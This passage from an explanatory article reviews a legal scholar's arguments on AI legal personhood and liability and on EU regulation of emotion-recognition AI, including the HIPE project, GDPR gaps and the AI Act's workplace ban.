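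His writings partly answer this. In the February paper he suggested that liability should depend on how much control someone has over the system, and that the liability of company directors could be a model. In a note to the 2019 chapter he quotes Parliament's idea of compulsory insurance taken out by producers, with a fund for uninsured damage. That insurance would pay for the dressings if it covered bad orders as well as accidents. But the money would come from the producers, and the law could require the same insurance for a robot that is only a tool. His point about people's fear of losing control doesn't help here, because even a perfectly obedient robot may have no money.

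Van den Hoven van Genderen cites Kurki, together with Gabriel Hallevy, only to support the point that an AI must be able to own property before it can be liable for damage. Kurki takes no side on whether AIs should be persons, but his analysis weakens the comparison between robots and slaves. A Roman master could give a slave a fund to trade with, the *peculium*, and take it back at will. Kurki compares this to a company subsidiary run by an AI, and concludes that such an AI is an extension of its owner's legal personality. A child is different, because a guardian can't simply take the child's property. By this reasoning, a robot under a guardian would be a separate legal person only if its owner couldn't take its money. Van den Hoven van Genderen did not make that a condition in 2017.

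Kurki provides an account of understanding norms that van den Hoven van Genderen lacked. On this account, an AI understands a contract well enough if its business partners can rely on it to adjust its behaviour to what it has signed, even if it has no inner experience of what a contract is. An examiner could test whether the AI adjusts its behaviour in this way.

Pagallo (2018) proposed that lawmakers consider new forms of "legal agenthood" for robots in contracts and business but reject full personhood for the foreseeable future. The cautious version of van den Hoven van Genderen's proposal, from February 2017, is similar.

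### Where EU law stands in 2026

The EU has not created electronic persons. The Commission left the idea out of its 2018 document on AI, as Pagallo noted in *Apples, oranges, robots*. In 2020 Parliament itself declared that AI systems did not need legal personality, and asked for strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for operators of high-risk AI.

In 2022 the Commission proposed a more modest reform, a directive that would have made it easier for victims to prove that an AI system caused their damage. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. That December, Parliament's legal affairs committee decided not to challenge the withdrawal in court, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action* records. Fault-based claims therefore fall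 under national law, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explains. A new Product Liability Directive does cover software, and member states must adopt it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to Chambers' *The EU's Approach to AI Liability*.

For the care robot, this means the social service would normally have to pay for the dressings. If a defect in the robot caused an injury, the client could claim against the manufacturer without proving fault.

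Novelli, Floridi and Sartor find in *AI as Legal Persons* that EU rules generally weigh against legal personhood for AI. Chesterman (2026) argues that existing law can deal with the gaps in accountability in the short term, though superintelligence might eventually require a deeper change. If Chesterman is right, the social and legal necessity that van den Hoven van Genderen made a condition of his proposal has not yet arisen.

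## What has he argued about AI that reads emotions?

Van den Hoven van Genderen accepts that AI that processes emotions needs regulation, but he thinks the EU has been too fearful in regulating it. He developed this view with Rosa Ballardini at the University of Lapland, while both worked on a research project whose business partners hoped to sell such systems. His position is surprising because he had spent years criticising weak privacy protection, though he had mostly criticised governments and police forces.

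In a typical emotional AI system, a camera, microphone or sensor records an outward sign, such as a frown, a raised voice or a fast pulse. Software then estimates what the person feels, and a service reacts to the estimate. Some systems also try to change the feeling, for example by adjusting the lights or the music.

### HIPE: a meeting room and a tram

HIPE, short for "Human-technology interoperability and artificial emotional intelligence", ran from May 2022 to late 2025, starting about three years after he joined the University of Lapland. VTT, Finland's state-owned technical research centre, led the project. The business partners were Helvar (lighting controls), Isku (furniture), Framery (office spaces), Teleste (transport technology), Ambientia (digital services) and the Mall of Tripla, a Helsinki shopping centre. Business Finland, the government's innovation agency, funded the project.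 It paid €351,500 of the €502,000 budget for Lapland's share, according to the university's *Business Finland funding for legal study of emotionally intelligent services* (2022).

VTT's *Meeting room senses activity* describes one result, a meeting room that monitors how a meeting is going. Cameras track which way people face and whether they are attending to each other or to their phones. Sensors in the chairs detect who is speaking and can measure heart rate variability, the small changes in the time between heartbeats, as a clue to how in tune the participants are with each other. Coloured lights show the participants how the meeting is progressing, and a summary follows.

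VTT's scientists say they protect privacy by analysing the group and collecting no data on individuals. This is hard to reconcile with chairs that detect who is speaking, or with the aim of noticing when one person dominates the discussion. The system has to measure each person before it can average the readings, even if it discards the individual readings at once.

The partners also built a system for trams. According to VTT's *AI-powered tram senses mood on board and prevents disturbances*, it estimates the mood on board from passengers' movements and facial expressions, and can pass the result to drivers, traffic operators and security staff so that they can prevent trouble. Teleste's *From Sci-Fi to Reality* describes a working prototype called "Comfort in Tram".

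Ballardini led the legal team and van den Hoven van Genderen was a researcher on it, according to the University of Lapland's 2022 announcement, *Human-technology Interaction Platform for artificial Emotional Intelligence*. The announcement calls him a "Professor of Practice", a title that his biographies don't use. The team studied the legal and ethical problems of these services and worked on proposals for better legislation. It also advised the companies on how to operate lawfully, so part of its role was to help the products succeed.

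### Why emotional data fit badly into data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to a closed list of sensitive data, such as data on health, religion and sexual orientation. An organisation may process these only under an exception, for example with the person's explicit consent. Häuselmann, Sears, Zard and colleagues (2023) point out in *EU law and emotion data* that emotions are not on the list.

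The level of protection therefore depends on which data the machine uses to infer the emotion. Heart rate counts as health data and gets the extra protection. Facial expressions normally don't, because biometric data (measurements of someone's body or behaviour) count as sensitive only if the purpose is to identify the person. In the meeting room, a system that infers an employee's anxiety from the chair's readings uses sensitive data, while one that infers it from the camera images uses ordinary personal data.

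Häuselmann and colleagues add that the conclusion that the employee is anxious is never itself sensitive data. This claim is probably too strong. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that data count as sensitive if they indirectly reveal sensitive information, and some inferences about mood clearly reveal something about mental health.

Emotional data can also fall outside the GDPR. A billboard at Piccadilly Circus in London chose its advertisements by the age, gender and mood of passers-by. If nobody can identify those people, the GDPR doesn't apply, and some European regulators seem to accept this argument.

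Consent is hard to rely on because passengers can't easily refuse the cameras and still take the tram, and employees may not feel free to refuse their employer. In *Consenting to the Use of Emotional Data by AI-Based Services*, Vesala, Riekkinen and Rankka (2025) find several practical problems with consent, as well as unresolved questions in other areas of law.

### Two conferences in Rovaniemi

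HIPE's legal team held its own conference at the University of Lapland in Rovaniemi on 6 June 2023. Van den Hoven van Genderen and Ballardini opened it with a talk, "Emotional data and AI, a legal Enigma?", according to the programme in the IPR University Center's *Ethical and Legal Aspects on Human-Technology Interoperability and AI Processing*. He also moderated the closing panel, which discussed whether empathy and privacy are essential in relations between people and the AI industry, and whether the law can regulate them.

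The second event was the annual Nordic Conference on Law and Information Technology, on 31 October and 1 November. The University of Lapland's *Nordic Conference on Law and Information Technology focuses on artificial intelligence* lists him and Ballardini as the contacts, so he probably helped to organise it. They spoke on "Legal Incentives for Innovations in the Emotional AI Domain", and he sat on a panel about proactive regulation.

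The talk shares its title with Ballardini, van den Hoven van Genderen and Nokelainen's journal article *Legal incentives for innovations in the emotional AI domain*, published in March 2024, so the article's abstract is a fair guide to the talk. They argue that emotional AI may harm people's autonomy, but that it also requires considerable investment, which patents and other intellectual property rights can encourage. Companies therefore need to know both whether they can protect an invention and whether the law will let them use it. The third author is probably the Tomi Nokelainen who was acting head of research and development at Framery, one of the HIPE partners.

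### Between Scylla and Charybdis

Van den Hoven van Genderen sets out his view most fully in *AI and Emotional data between the Scylla and Charybdis of European Regulation* (2024), written with Ballardini. The title refers to a monster, Scylla, and a whirlpool, Charybdis, that sailors in Greek myth had to steer between. Scylla stands for over-strict data protection, and Charybdis for the uncertainty around the EU's AI and data rules. They say they never doubted that technology with such strong effects needs regulation, but they worry that rules against unknown risks will discourage the development of useful systems, such as cars that detect when a driver is sleepy or stadium cameras that detect aggression.

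They start with patents. The European Patent Convention, which is separate from EU law, bars patents on inventions whose commercial use would be contrary to morality or *ordre public* (roughly, the basic order of society). They argue that the GDPR and the AI Act may shape what counts as European morality, which could make an invention meant to evoke emotions unpatentable. This is a prediction, as they knew of no appeal decision on such an invention. Their argument is also weakened by the convention's next clause, which they don't quote and which says that use is not immoral merely because a law prohibits it.

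They expect advancing technology to make nearly all data identifiable and sensitive under the GDPR, so developers would have to explain their systems and obtain explicit consent. But consent is only one of six legal grounds for processing ordinary personal data. Another, which they don't discuss, is the company's own legitimate interests. If Häuselmann and colleagues are right that facial expressions are not normally sensitive data, a system that reads only faces could often rely on legitimate interests instead of consent.

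They worry that investors may hold back if the EU's data-sharing rules require them to reveal trade secrets. Under the draft Data Act they cite, a company could refuse access only by showing that disclosure was highly likely to cause it serious economic damage.

They object most to the AI Act, then still a draft, because it restricts systems before anyone has shown that they do harm. They recommend that the EU:

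- reward systems that increase people's comfort and well-being, instead of concentrating on controls and bans;
- extend the draft's exception for approved therapeutic uses to more kinds of emotional AI;
- leave harmful inventions to existing law on liability, privacy, human rights and crime.

The last recommendation is awkward, because existing privacy law is also the danger they call Scylla. They also argue that penalising actions that don't yet exist would go against legal certainty. Yet a rule that a company can read before it builds a product normally gives it more certainty than a lawsuit afterwards. In 2008 van den Hoven van Genderen wanted the law to specify in advance which data the police could process and why. A better version of their argument is that lawmakers can't write precise rules for technology they don't yet understand.

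They give no example of a company that dropped a product because of EU rules, and they concede that the situation is "probably" not as bad as their title suggests. HIPE's partners built their prototypes while the AI Act was still being passed, though building a prototype is much easier than selling a lawful product.

### The AI Act as adopted

The authors finished writing in December 2023, before the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. In the main text, they describe a full ban on emotion recognition that the European Parliament had proposed, and in a footnote they report the narrower ban that negotiators agreed on. The narrower ban became law and prohibits AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.

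The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. Unlike the GDPR, it doesn't require the data to identify anyone, so facial expressions can count.

| Use | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| A car that detects a sleepy driver | Not emotion recognition, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state |
| A meeting room that infers employees' emotions from faces or heartbeats | Illegal since 2 February 2025, unless for medical or safety reasons |
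| A shop or tram that infers customers' moods from their faces | Legal in principle, but high-risk; the operator must inform people |
| Software that infers mood only from the words of a message | Outside the definition, because the words are not biometric data |

The duty to inform people has applied since 2 August 2026. The other duties for high-risk systems, which include risk management, accuracy testing, record-keeping and human oversight, were due to apply from the same day. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so the tram's makers probably have until then to comply.

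The law therefore restricts emotional AI less than the two authors feared. Their first example, the sleepy-driver alert, falls outside the emotion rules. They also complained that a ban on real-time biometric identification in public places would block many beneficial uses. In its final form, that ban covers only law enforcement, and it applies only to identifying people, which a tram system doesn't need to do to estimate passengers' moods.

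HIPE's meeting room is a harder case because attention and participation are not obviously emotions, and VTT mostly avoids the word when describing the room. If a regulator decided that the room does infer emotions, smoother meetings would hardly count as a medical or safety reason. The Act exempts systems built solely for research, which may cover the prototype but not a commercial version. The tram is also the driver's workplace, so its cameras should ignore the driver.

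### The case for stricter limits

Van den Hoven van Genderen, Ballardini and VTT's Sari Järvinen edited *Emotional Data Applications and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Society* (2025), which includes work by scholars who want more protection. The book grew out of HIPE and has chapters on facial coding, liability for damage, AI in lecture rooms and the sale of emotional AI services to workplaces.

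In one chapter, *A Duty of Loyalty for Emotion Data*, Hartzog and Richards (2025) argue that companies should have a legal duty to act in the interests of the people whose emotions they record. Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, had presented the idea at the June 2023 conference. Under this duty, if a shop's cameras detected that a customer was sad, the shop could perhaps turn down the music, but it couldn't use the sadness to sell the customer something expensive. A company that broke the duty would be liable. This should suit van den Hoven van Genderen better than a ban, because it leaves the technology legal and restricts what companies do with it.

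Häuselmann and colleagues give examples of how companies could exploit emotional data. An advertiser might show a video game to people whose data suggest they are sad, or an airline might charge more to someone who seems anxious about getting a ticket. The victims may never learn why they saw that advertisement or price, so they are unlikely to sue, which is a serious problem for the proposal to rely on existing liability law.

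It is also uncertain whether the technology works. Many systems assume that a few basic emotions produce the same facial expressions in everyone, an idea that psychologists have disputed for decades. Van den Hoven van Genderen and Ballardini don't discuss this, and write as if AI will be able to interpret emotions correctly. In the preamble to the AI Act, EU lawmakers cite two known risks to help justify the ban, the limited reliability of emotion recognition and the power that employers and schools have over people.

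Other critics think the adopted rules still leave gaps. McStay objects in *Soft law for unintentional empathy* that the Act relies on a crude idea of emotion as something a machine can read from the body. A system might respond to people's feelings without labelling them as happy or angry, and it is unclear how to govern such a system. Confortini asks in *Emotions Recognition Systems and Data Economy* whether the EU should recognise "neuro-rights" to protect people from mind-reading technology, and suggests ways to close loopholes in existing law.

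The Act's definition of biometric data may contain one such loophole, because it covers only personal data. A company that convinced regulators its cameras identify nobody, as with the Piccadilly billboard, might escape both the GDPR and the AI Act's emotion rules. Passengers on a mood-sensing tram would then have no right under either law to know that it was reading their faces.
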